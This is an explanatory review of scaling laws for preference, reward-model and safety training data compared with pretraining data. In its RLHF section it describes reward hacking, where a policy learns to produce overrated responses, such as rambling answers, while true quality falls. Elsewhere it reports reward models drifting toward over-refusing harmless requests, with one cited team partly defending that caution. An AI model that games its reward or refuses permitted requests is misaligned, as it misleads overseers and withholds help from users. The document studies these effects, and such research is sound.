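# How safety and preference training data scale compared with pretraining data

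## What is a scaling law, and what counts as safety or preference data?

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of one), a stage called pretraining. Developers then train the model on much smaller collections of data that shape its behaviour, including which requests it declines, which of two answers it favours and how it treats users. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts how an error or a score changes as data, model size or computing power grows. These formulas work well enough for pretraining that companies use them to plan very expensive runs. It is less clear how the data that shape behaviour scale, partly because the question "does it scale like pretraining data?" has at least three meanings.

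### The pretraining law

In its simplest form the law for data is

L(D) = E + B / D^b

Here D is the number of training tokens and L is the loss, the average penalty per predicted token. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so it is close to zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. E is the floor, the loss that remains however much data of the same kind a developer adds. The coefficient B sets the size of the part that more data can remove, at a given amount of data, and the exponent b sets how fast that part shrinks. Plotting log(L − E) against log D gives a straight line with slope −b. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, cautions that slopes differ between experimental regimes, so the law is a local empirical model, not a theorem.

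The first widely used estimates came from OpenAI. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens and found a data exponent of 0.095. Their formula had no floor, though they wrote that the curve must flatten before the loss reaches zero. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with an extra term for model size to more than 400 runs on roughly 5 to 500 billion tokens. They got a data exponent of 0.28 and a floor of 1.69. They interpreted the floor as the entropy of natural text, the part of language that no predictor could guess.

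Both exponents are now mainly of historical interest. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data for 240 of the training runs from 2022 by reading the position and colour of each dot in a published figure. They fitted the same formula again and got a floor of 1.82, a coefficient of 2,085 and an exponent of 0.366. The original fit was wrong because the fitting program stopped too early. The original error bars were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs.

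With the refitted numbers and a model large enough that its size does not matter, the reducible loss, B/D^b, is 0.458 at 10 billion tokens, 0.197 at 100 billion, and 0.085 at a trillion. Each tenfold increase in text multiplies it by 10^−0.366, or 0.43, which removes 57% of the remaining reducible loss. The total loss falls proportionally much less, from 2.28 to 2.01 to 1.90, because it includes a constant floor. With the exponent of 0.28, the same tenfold increase would remove about 48% of the reducible loss, and with Kaplan's 0.095, about 20%.

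The missing floor probably explains part of the gap between 0.095 and 0.366. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov, 2026) shows that leaving the floor out of a fit can make an exponent look less than half its real size. On log-log axes, the refitted curve's total loss, including the floor, has a slope of 0.135 at one billion tokens and 0.074 at ten billion. The curve's slope reaches Kaplan's 0.095 between those two sizes, within the range of data his team used. The two teams used different text and tokenizers, so the match is only suggestive.

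The refitted exponent is also uncertain. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the same runs separately for each model size, the exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. The exponent also trades off with the floor, because a curve with a low floor and a gentle slope can pass through the same points as one with a high floor and a steep slope, and the two diverge only further out. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), two ways of choosing the training runs, on the same Wikipedia text, gave an exponent of 0.39 with a floor of zero and an exponent of 0.71 with a floor of 0.76. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) searched for alternative curves that fit four published sets of runs at least as well as the standard procedure's curve. At 300 times the largest training run, the curves' estimates of the computing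 power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

All of that concerns pretraining, where researchers can draw on hundreds of runs. A study of safety data that tries only three data sizes cannot test the shape of the curve, because some curve of the form above will fit any three error rates measured at tenfold steps exactly, as long as the second improvement is smaller than the first.

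Other kinds of data may also not share pretraining's exponent, since in two studies the exponent depends on what the model learns from. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the exponent from two measurable properties of the text: how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context lengthens, and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance. The prediction agreed with the learning curves of trained models. Barkeshli and colleagues complicate this explanation, because they got power laws even from random walks on graphs, which have no power-law structure. But the exponent for that data was about 0.75, compared with 0.51 when similarly small models trained on real text.

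### Three other shapes

Fine-tuning studies often find different curves, such as logarithmic growth, in which each doubling of the data adds the same number of points to a score. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023) reports this pattern for LLaMA models (an open family from Meta) fine-tuned on fractions of a set of school maths problems. The pattern was stable from an eighth of the set upward, and better models gained less from each doubling.

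Another shape is early saturation. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025), models improved as the number of fine-tuning examples rose from 60 to 240, peaked there, and often got markedly worse with more. One experiment can produce several shapes. In *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*, Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the same models separately on maths, code and general conversation, using from 1/256 of each dataset to all of it. Conversational ability appeared with about 1,000 examples and then improved slowly, while maths kept improving. Code performance was erratic in the two smaller models and grew roughly logarithmically with data in the largest.

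A threshold followed by improvement is hard to predict because the early data shows no sign of it. The closest example in preference data is in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), where the training loss of a 72-billion-parameter model declined steadily and then dropped suddenly at around 12.6 million comparisons. This example fits only loosely, because the loss was already improving before the drop.

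The table gives invented error rates, in percent, for each shape.

| Shape | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples | 100,000 examples | Rule behind the row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law with a floor | 40 | 20 | 11 | Floor of 5, exponent of 0.37 |
| Logarithmic growth | 40 | 28 | 16 | 12 points off for each tenfold increase |
| Early saturation | 11 | 10 | 10 | Nearly all the gain comes before 1,000 |
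| Threshold, then improvement | 40 | 40 | 18 | No change up to 20,000, then a power law with exponent 0.5 |

Between 1,000 and 10,000 examples, the last two rows both look flat. A developer who stopped there would conclude that more data was useless in both cases, and would be badly wrong about one of them. The logarithmic row reaches zero error at about two million examples, so the rule has to break somewhere before that. A power law close to its floor is also hard to tell from saturation by eye. Barkeshli and colleagues checked this for pretraining by fitting an exponential curve, which levels off much faster, to the same points. The power law's squared error was 50 to 100 times smaller. Any claim that a kind of safety data follows a power law needs a similar comparison.

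### What one unit of data is

Developers train models in stages and count the data differently at each one. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents all the stages for an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The first is pretraining, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code and other text. Developers count this data in tokens, and the model is trained to predict each one.

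Midtraining comes next, and Olmo's used 100 billion tokens. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) acknowledges that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training that is shorter than the former and longer than the latter, usually with more specialised data. Data is still measured in tokens at this stage, and safety data consists of documents, such as texts about how an AI system should behave.

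In supervised fine-tuning, the unit is an example, which pairs a prompt with a response that the model learns to imitate. These examples include refusals and demonstrations of good conduct. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is next-token prediction, as in pretraining, but scored only on the response. Examples vary widely in length. A refusal may be one sentence long, while Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, kept conversations of up to 32,768 tokens. Some teams use other units instead. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects a model's later conduct, gives the size of its fine-tuning stage as about 4 billion tokens, and *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese model family, reports chunks of about 64,000 tokens.

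Reward modelling uses preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the better one. The reward model learns to give each response a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, turns two scores into a probability:

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of zero gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The loss for a pair is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the response that the label favours:

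loss = −log P(preferred response wins)

A reward model that gives both responses in a pair the same score therefore has a loss of 0.69 on that pair. If it scores the preferred response 1 point higher, the loss is 0.31, and if it scores the other response 1 point higher, the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the pairs.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model being trained, called the policy, writes responses to a set of prompts, and the reward model scores them. Training maximises the average score minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. At this stage, one unit of data is a prompt, or perhaps a sampled response. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) sampled from 1 to 16 responses per prompt in *Does RLHF Scale?*, so the same list of prompts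 could yield very different amounts of training.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, its unit of data, without a reward model. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes it as making the preferred response relatively more likely while a penalty keeps the policy near a reference model. DPO also uses the Bradley-Terry model, but replaces the learned score with β·log(π/π₀), where π is the probability the policy gives to a response, π₀ is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

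Liu and colleagues at AMD trained Instella-MoE, an open model, on 7.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 100 billion in midtraining. They then used about 2.9 million fine-tuning examples, 150,000 preference pairs and 29,800 prompts for reinforcement learning.

"Preference" describes a data format and "safety" describes a subject, so the two overlap only in part. In Instella's preference pairs, the preferred response came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, with no human judge and no particular focus on harm. Wang and colleagues built their pairs from votes on a question-and-answer forum. Conversely, a set of refusals is safety data but contains no comparisons. Data without a safety label can also contain safety prompts. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines a published mix of 378,301 preference pairs in which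 no source carries a safety label, and finds 14,534 pairs that repeat a safety prompt from the fine-tuning stage word for word. The share of safety data in that mix is therefore zero if counted by source label, about 4% if counted by exact prompt matches, and higher if paraphrased prompts are included.

### Why the curves are hard to compare

Pretraining studies report loss. Reward-model studies usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. Refusal studies report a harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, which many papers call attack success rate. These metrics have different baselines and limits. Guessing gives 50% pairwise accuracy, and no model can reach 100% where human judges disagree. A model can reach a harmful-compliance rate of zero by declining every request, so careful studies also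 measure over-refusal, the declining of harmless requests that look harmful.

The choice of metric can also change the shape of the curve. Pairwise accuracy measures only which response scored higher. If more data widens the score gap on a pair from 0.1 to 2, the loss on that pair falls from 0.64 to 0.13, but accuracy stays the same. All-or-nothing scores can instead exaggerate improvement. If a task takes 50 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that is 90% reliable per step succeeds 0.5% of the time. At 99% reliability it succeeds 61% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 95% of the time. The error per step fell tenfold each time, following a power law, but the score on the whole task looks like a threshold.

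Researchers can convert one metric into another. *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy* (2026) converts benchmark scores into a common "pseudo-loss", then still fits a separate floor and exponent for each benchmark. A different conversion would give different exponents. The test set matters as much. In the forum-vote experiment, loss fell as a power law on some tests and showed no trend on others, with the same model and the same training pairs.

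The claim that safety data scales like pretraining data should be split into three. "Same shape" means that a power law with a floor describes both. This is the weakest of the three claims, because the same formula appears in fields unrelated to language. *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) fits it to biological data from individual cells, and *Predict before you train* (2026) fits it to simulated or recorded particle collisions.

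Two scaling laws have the same exponent if ten times more data brings the same proportional improvement in both. The exponents in those two fields differ widely, even though the formula is the same. The cell data has an exponent of 0.57, so a tenfold increase in data removes 73% of the reducible loss. The particle data has an exponent of 0.059, so the same increase removes only 13%.

Two scaling curves with the same exponent can require very different amounts of data, which is what matters to a developer with a budget. If both exponents are 0.366 but one curve has ten times the coefficient of the other, that curve needs about 540 times as much data to reach the same reducible loss. The comparison also depends on the unit. If every response in Instella's 150,000 preference pairs filled that stage's 16,384-token limit, the pairs would total about 4.9 billion tokens, or 0.07% of the pretraining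 text. The information added by the labels is 150,000 choices between two options.

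## Do reward models keep improving with more preference data?

Reward models are a good place to look for a scaling law like the one for pretraining, because researchers have trained them on anything from a few hundred preference pairs to tens of millions. The results depend heavily on what the pairs are about and who judges the test. With more data, reward models keep getting better at spotting mistakes, but they often stop getting better at matching people's tastes early on.

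### The first measurements

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) compared imitation learning, which trains a model to reproduce the good response, with preference modelling, which trains it to score the good response above a bad one, as a reward model does. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Preference modelling did better on tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as choosing the better of two summaries, and its advantage tended to grow with model size. The two methods performed about equally on tasks with a right and a wrong answer, such as judging whether a Python function passes its tests.

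The team, at the AI company Anthropic, also tried to reduce the number of human labels needed. Between pretraining and the final preference data, they trained the models on millions of pairs from public sources: votes on Reddit and on StackExchange (a network of question-and-answer forums), and Wikipedia edits that undid vandalism. In models above about a billion parameters, this extra stage clearly raised accuracy when 500 pairs of the final data followed, and helped less when 5,000 followed. Public data can therefore replace some targeted labels, but it helps less as a developer collects more of them.

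Accuracy also rose when the team replaced each ranking of two texts in the public data with separate judgments that one was good and the other bad. The gain was about 5 points at 500 pairs and 2 points at 5,000. Askell and colleagues think a model trained on a forum's rankings has to unlearn them when the next task ranks things differently.

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how reward model accuracy grows with data. Crowdworkers talked with a language model and, at each turn, picked the more helpful of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful answers and picked the more harmful response. The two tasks produced about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmfulness comparisons. Each reward model saw each comparison once, so its accuracy partway through training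 shows roughly what a smaller dataset would have achieved. Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons and with the logarithm of model size, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters.

The trends were less steady for the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data than for either alone, and an older dataset of summary comparisons showed no simple trend. A reward model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other, so adding only helpfulness pairs would not have improved harmlessness. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Hou and colleagues found that more varied prompts help more than additional responses to each prompt.

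### Fifteen million forum votes

The largest test of whether preference data has a scaling law is the forum-vote experiment by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team. They first compared forums to choose a source of data. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 preference pairs from StackExchange scored 84.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, against 77.0% for Reddit pairs and 69.0% for pairs from Quora, another question-and-answer site. Pairs from StackExchange's mathematics board alone did almost as well as pairs from the whole site, so topic mattered less than which community voted.

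They then collected every usable StackExchange pair, about 15 million, or 30 billion tokens. Each pair consists of two answers to one question, and the answer with more net votes counts as the better one. Models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters went through this data once. The main evaluation used 12 test sets:

- Three contain planted flaws, such as an inserted factual error or a well-written answer to a different question.
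- Six have checkable answers, in mathematics, code, science and other knowledge, and instruction following.
- Three measure taste. The judges were visitors to Chatbot Arena (a website where people compare chatbots), trained annotators, and GPT-4.

The table shows how the test loss changed as the number of forum pairs grew. The last two rows are safety tests, which the team reported separately from the 12.

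| Test | 1.5B model | 7B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | Fell | Fell | Fell |
| Checkable answers | No improvement on any test | Fell weakly on two, rose on some harder ones | Fell on all six |
| Taste | No downward trend | No downward trend | No downward trend |
| RewardBench safety | Fell throughout | Fell, then levelled off | Fell, then levelled off |
| RMB harmlessness | Fell | Levelled off | Rose |

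The improvement on planted flaws matters for safety because a policy can exploit a reward model that gives high scores to polished but inaccurate answers. Bai and colleagues had found this weakness in their 52-billion-parameter reward model, which scored a fluent but inaccurate account of US presidential elections well above an honest "I don't know". Wang and colleagues suggest that such weaknesses come partly from too little training data, and the steady fall at all three model sizes supports this.

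They describe the falling curves as power laws, but give no exponent or floor. The experiment therefore supports only the weakest version of the claim, that the curves for preference data and pretraining data have the same shape. The results on checkable answers also show that any such law depends on model size. On some of the harder tests, more data made the 7-billion-parameter model worse and the 72-billion-parameter model better. The experiment included no model between those sizes, so it doesn't show where the change happens.

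The safety results are less encouraging. On RewardBench's safety section, the two larger models levelled off at more than 90% accuracy, which leaves little room to measure further progress. On the harmlessness section of RMB, a benchmark that relies mainly on GPT-4's judgments with human checks, the largest model got worse with more data. Another benchmark, RM-Bench, helps to explain this because it separates harmful requests from harmless ones that look harmful. Loss on the harmful requests fell and then levelled off, but loss on the harmless ones rose late in training because the reward models increasingly favoured caution where the benchmark counts answering as correct. Wang and colleagues partly defend this caution by arguing that advice about weapons in a game, for example, might carry over to real ones, though most developers would still call it over-refusal.

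In another comparison by the same team, accuracy on harmlessness also did not consistently improve with more data. They trained 72-billion-parameter reward models, without the forum stage, on three public preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 pairs. Accuracy on a test of academic knowledge rose with dataset size, from 70.2% to 72.4% to 79.0%. On RMB harmlessness it was 69.4%, 69.6% and 60.5%, so the model trained on the largest dataset scored about nine points below the other two. The datasets differ in content as well as size, so these results do not isolate the effect of size.

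Starting from the forum-trained model raised the knowledge score by 4.8 points with the smallest dataset, 2.7 with the middle one and 0.3 with the largest. Askell and colleagues found the same pattern with far fewer pairs. At this model size, forum training improved harmlessness with the smallest dataset and reduced it slightly with the other two.

### Does style explain the flat curves?

Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of progress on taste partly to style, especially length. At first, their reward models favoured long answers more than the forum's voters did. On pairs where voters preferred the longer answer, accuracy was 82% very early in training and stayed near that level. On pairs where voters preferred the shorter answer, accuracy started at 57% and rose with the logarithm of the amount of data. With more data, the models therefore learned to stop favouring long answers. If a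 test's judges favour long answers, a model that has learned this will look worse to them.

To check whether style alone had hidden the progress, the team predicted the judges' choices from both the gap in reward scores and the differences in length, lists, headings and bold text. If it had, the loss should have started to fall with more data once the prediction accounted for style.

Even after allowing for style, the loss did not improve with more data. The adjustment made a substantial difference to the Chatbot Arena and GPT-4 results, and the difference grew with training, as the style explanation predicts. The 72-billion-parameter model also then outperformed the 7-billion one, except on GPT-4's judgments. But on the test with trained annotators, the adjustment changed almost nothing, and the curve was also flat. Style could therefore reasonably explain why the larger model looked no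 better than the smaller one, but it does not explain well why more data did not help. The team calls the lack of improvement an open question and suspects that forum voters and the judges also differ in ways that it did not measure.

Another of their experiments supports that suspicion, because whether more data helped depended on the instructions given to an AI judge. They had the reward models pick the best of 256 responses to each prompt, then scored the picks on two tests that use AI judges. Arena Hard's judge is told to consider whether answers are helpful, relevant and concise, and scores on that test kept rising up to about 10 million pairs. AlpacaEval's judge is told only to choose the best output from a human perspective, and the 72-billion-parameter model's score peaked at 0.6 million pairs.

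### Disagreement as a floor

Label disagreement is another possible cause of flat curves. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers chose the same response only about 63% of the time. The check covered about 320 comparisons, so the figure could be off by five points.

A simple model shows what this does to a test. Suppose that on every pair, a share p of all judges prefers response A, and that the test label comes from one judge picked at random. Two random judges agree if both choose A or both choose B:

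agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 63% requires p to be about 0.755. A perfect reward model would choose A every time, yet it would match the test label on only 75.5% of pairs. Even a model that predicts p exactly has a loss of 0.56, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives both responses a probability of 0.5. Starting from that uninformed model, more data can therefore reduce the loss by at most about 0.13.

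The ceiling also depends on how disagreement is spread across pairs. Suppose instead that judges are unanimous on 26% of pairs and split evenly on the rest. Agreement is again 63%, because 0.26 + 0.74 × 0.5 = 0.63, but a perfect reward model also scores 63%. If all judges come from one population and choose independently, 63% agreement is compatible with any ceiling between 63% and 75.5%.

Noise of this kind can hide much of a reward model's progress. In the version with the higher ceiling, a model that misses the majority's choice on 20% of pairs has a measured error of 34.7%. If more data cuts the misses to 5%, the measured error falls only to 27.1%. The true error has fallen by three quarters but the measured error by only about a fifth, so a plot of measured error alone could easily suggest that the model has almost stopped improving.

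Random errors in the training labels, by contrast, average out over many pairs, but the reward model needs more data. In standard bounds for learning from randomly flipped labels, the amount needed grows with 1/(2p − 1)², where p is the probability that a label is correct. This factor is about 3.8 at p = 0.755. In a scaling law, it raises the coefficient but doesn't change the exponent. Averaging may explain why Bai and colleagues' largest reward model, trained only on crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

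However, noisy labels cannot explain all of the forum-vote results. Noise puts a floor under the loss, which makes the curve level off, but some of the losses on taste rose. For a loss to rise, the reward model has to become more confident in choices that the judges reject, which suggests that the forum voters and the judges have different tastes. Scores on the Chatbot Arena test could also have gone higher. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on 800,000 StackExchange pairs matched 62.8% of the test's votes, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on other data has since matched 77.3%.

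### Curated pairs against bulk pairs

That model comes from Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The team, at Skywork AI, gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage of selection, people carefully checked a small set of pairs. Language models then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples, and the team kept adding pairs that resembled those the current reward model got wrong. This stage produced about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and language models filtered the remaining millions without human help, checking whether each label agreed with what they had learned.

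The team compared curated and uncurated data in an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the starting reward model. Adding curated pairs kept raising the average benchmark score, with the biggest gains when the most data was added. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 290,000 pairs from the curated mixture, 1.8% of the total, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters.

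Careful human work made much of the difference. Filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points to the average score. The team also tried three levels of human checking, starting from a reward model that scored 71.0:

| What the human checkers had | Score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| Also notes on the task and what a good answer needs | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and the full checking rules | 74.2 |

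The same people checked a different subset of the data in each of the three rounds. Reward models trained on these subsets before the checking differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from human judgment alone could be chance. The 3.2-point gain is much too large for that.

Harmlessness also improved. An earlier Skywork reward model on the same 8-billion-parameter base scored 56.8% on RMB's harder harmlessness test, in which the best response has to beat several others, and the new one scored 82.8%. The gain was smaller on the easier safety section of a newer version of RewardBench, where a different early Skywork model on that base had already scored 93.3% and the new one scored 96.7%.

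Filtering preference data helps most when the source is poor. When Wang and colleagues used an existing reward model to filter forum pairs, the RewardBench score of a model trained on Quora data rose from 69.0% to 85.4%, while the score of one trained on StackExchange data rose only from 84.4% to 84.9%.

The two teams disagree about what a filter removes. Wang and colleagues trained models on the rejected pairs and found that these models matched only about 38% of Chatbot Arena votes. Reversing every choice would give about 62%, as good as training on accepted pairs. Liu and colleagues swapped the labels on discarded pairs and added them to the training data, which raised their best model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6. They regard the original labels as mistakes that swapping corrects. Wang and colleagues think that the labels record what a community really preferred, and that filtering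 replaces this with the preferences built into the filter.

The Skywork team is surely right about mathematics answers, since a label that favours the wrong answer is an error whoever gave it. Better benchmark scores cannot show whether the team is also right about matters of taste, because the filter may simply favour the same answers as the benchmark's judges. The same doubt applies to the 77.3% on Chatbot Arena votes. The Skywork data includes human-labelled pairs from many public collections, so the gain may come from labellers who are more like the Arena voters.

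Preference pairs made without human labels can train a better reward model than curated pairs. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained reward models for image descriptions on pairs that cost almost nothing to make. They took a caption from the web, changed one fact in it, such as the color of a fence, and treated the original as the better response. With 15,000 pairs of each kind, models trained on these automatic pairs scored 2 to 5 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on curated pairs. However, this comparison trained only a few thousand parameters. Training the whole model on the same curated pairs raised its accuracy by 11 points, so the restriction explains at least some of the curated pairs' lower scores.

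Using four times as many automatic pairs changed the benchmark score by at most 1.4 points. Such early saturation is unsurprising with so few trainable parameters. The team also trained two reward models on separate parts of the automatic data, divided by how visible the changed fact was to another image model. Their benchmark scores were similar, but they differed by 6.4 points in how well they judged invented details. A flat benchmark score therefore does not show that the choice of data no longer matters.

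A developer can also put more information into each pair. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained reward models on the same 60,000 preference pairs, with written human critiques for none, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000 of them. The models, which write out a judgment before they score, improved consistently with more critiques, although the number of pairs did not change.

### Which preferences follow a pretraining-like law?

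The clearest fitted law comes from a reward model that learned without any preference labels. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, sampled responses from many language models. They trained reward models to give two responses from the same language model a higher score than two responses from different ones. A much smaller set of human rankings came afterwards. For the label-free stage they trained five models, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, on up to 54 billion tokens, and fitted

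L = 0.9 · N^−0.0425 and L = 2.4 · C^−0.0342

where N is the number of parameters and C is the computing power used in training. Ten times the parameters lowers the loss by about 9%, and ten times the computing power by about 8%. The fits are very close, but like Kaplan's they have no floor, which can make exponents look too small. The team made sure that data was plentiful and did not vary it separately, so there is no exponent for data.

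In this task, as with planted flaws and mathematics answers, the right label does not depend on who is judging. Preference data of this kind scales most like pretraining text, provided the model is large enough.

Reward models can also get better at predicting taste with more data if the data show who made each choice. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) describes each user's preferences as a weighted mix of a few shared reward functions. On PRISM, a dataset that links choices to individual people, performance rose with both model size and the amount of training data, and the gap between small and large models narrowed as the data grew. Suppose that three quarters of users always want detailed answers and the rest always want short ones. A reward model that ignores the user can match at most 75% of choices, while one that identifies the user could match all of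 them. Some of the error that remains with ordinary preference data therefore comes from not knowing who made each choice, and adding more anonymous pairs would not remove it.

Safety preferences fall on both sides of this divide. Judges mostly agree about plainly harmful requests, and reward models' scores on those rise quickly, then level off near the maximum. The right response to a borderline request depends on where the developer wants to draw the line, and training on millions of forum votes moved reward models away from the line used in the benchmarks. Curated data did much better on harmlessness, but nobody has fitted a curve to those results. For human preference data in general, these studies support at most the claim that its scaling curve has the same shape as the one for pretraining data. Without a data exponent and a floor measured on the same test, nobody can say whether ten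 times more preference pairs would help as much as ten times more pretraining text.

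## How much of a better reward model reaches the trained policy?

Developers build reward models to train policies, so they care most about how the policy's performance scales. The power laws from the forum-vote experiment describe only the reward model's test loss. A policy may gain little from a better reward model, because the policy learns to produce whatever scores highly, including responses the reward model overrates.

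### How a rising score can hide falling quality

At the start of RLHF, the policy's responses resemble those in the preference data, so the reward model's scores are a fairly reliable guide to their quality. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely. At first most of these are better, so quality rises with the score. Later the policy moves towards responses unlike any in the preference data, where the scores are less reliable. For example, if the longer answer was usually the better one in the preference pairs, the reward model may score a rambling answer above a complete one, and the policy will then learn to ramble. Its score keeps rising while its quality falls. Researchers call this overoptimization, and they often call the resulting behaviour reward hacking.

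Measuring how much of a reward model's improvement reaches the policy requires judging the true quality of responses at every stage, which would take a huge number of human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. Because the gold model is correct by definition, the experiment measures a proxy's errors in imitating the gold model, but not the errors of human judges.

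The team optimised with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n responses to a prompt, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Given 10 responses to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy picked "A sponge". Given 100, it picked a description of a tornado full of debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34.

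Averaged over many prompts, the gold scores followed two formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The fitted coefficient α reflects how much quality improves with optimization, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 4 for 150 responses and 10 for 60,000.

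The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which takes about 150 responses. A better reward model that halved β would double the peak gain to 2, but reaching it would take about 24 million responses. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000.

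Not every error in a reward model makes the gold score fall. If a proxy's score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the gold score would always rise with the proxy score, but more slowly. If the noise had the same variance as the gold scores, half of any gain in proxy score would be a gain in gold score. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mostly to responses outside the reward model's training data. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an imperfect proxy can produce other curves, including steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery.

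### How does the peak depend on the number of comparisons?

Gao and colleagues found that training the reward model on more comparisons raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but the team wrote that the coefficients' scaling with data was "not as cleanly described".

Very small datasets had a clearer effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models barely beat chance, and optimising against a proxy of any size achieved very little. Above that threshold, all the proxies improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data barely helped. Guessing gives a test loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686, four passes gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 gave 0.655.

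Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supplied the missing law for data. They proved that the gain in true quality can be no larger than

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest KL divergence from the starting policy that the developer allows, and σ is the standard deviation of quality among responses. The overlap p is the share of all responses that could serve as answers to a given prompt. It stands for how well comparisons made on one prompt carry over to others. Leaving out the constants, the gain grows as the square root of log M or of K, whichever is smaller.

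The proof treats training as choosing the best of many randomly drawn responses. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 10 responses is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. Each tenfold increase in the number of responses adds less than the one before. In general, the expected quality of the best of n responses is at most σ·√(2 log n) above the mean, where σ is the standard deviation.

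The data limit arises because M comparisons include at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. Even a perfect learner can therefore do no better than the best of about 2pM draws. K sets a similar limit. A policy that stays within a KL divergence of K from the starting policy can concentrate on roughly the best one in e^K of the starting policy's responses, so n is e^K.

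Aouad and colleagues also showed that a developer can get close to this limit by taking about √(2M) responses and comparing every pair once, which ranks them all. With 300,000 comparisons, a developer could rank about 775 responses this way. When M and K are large, the gain is within a factor of about √2 of the upper bound.

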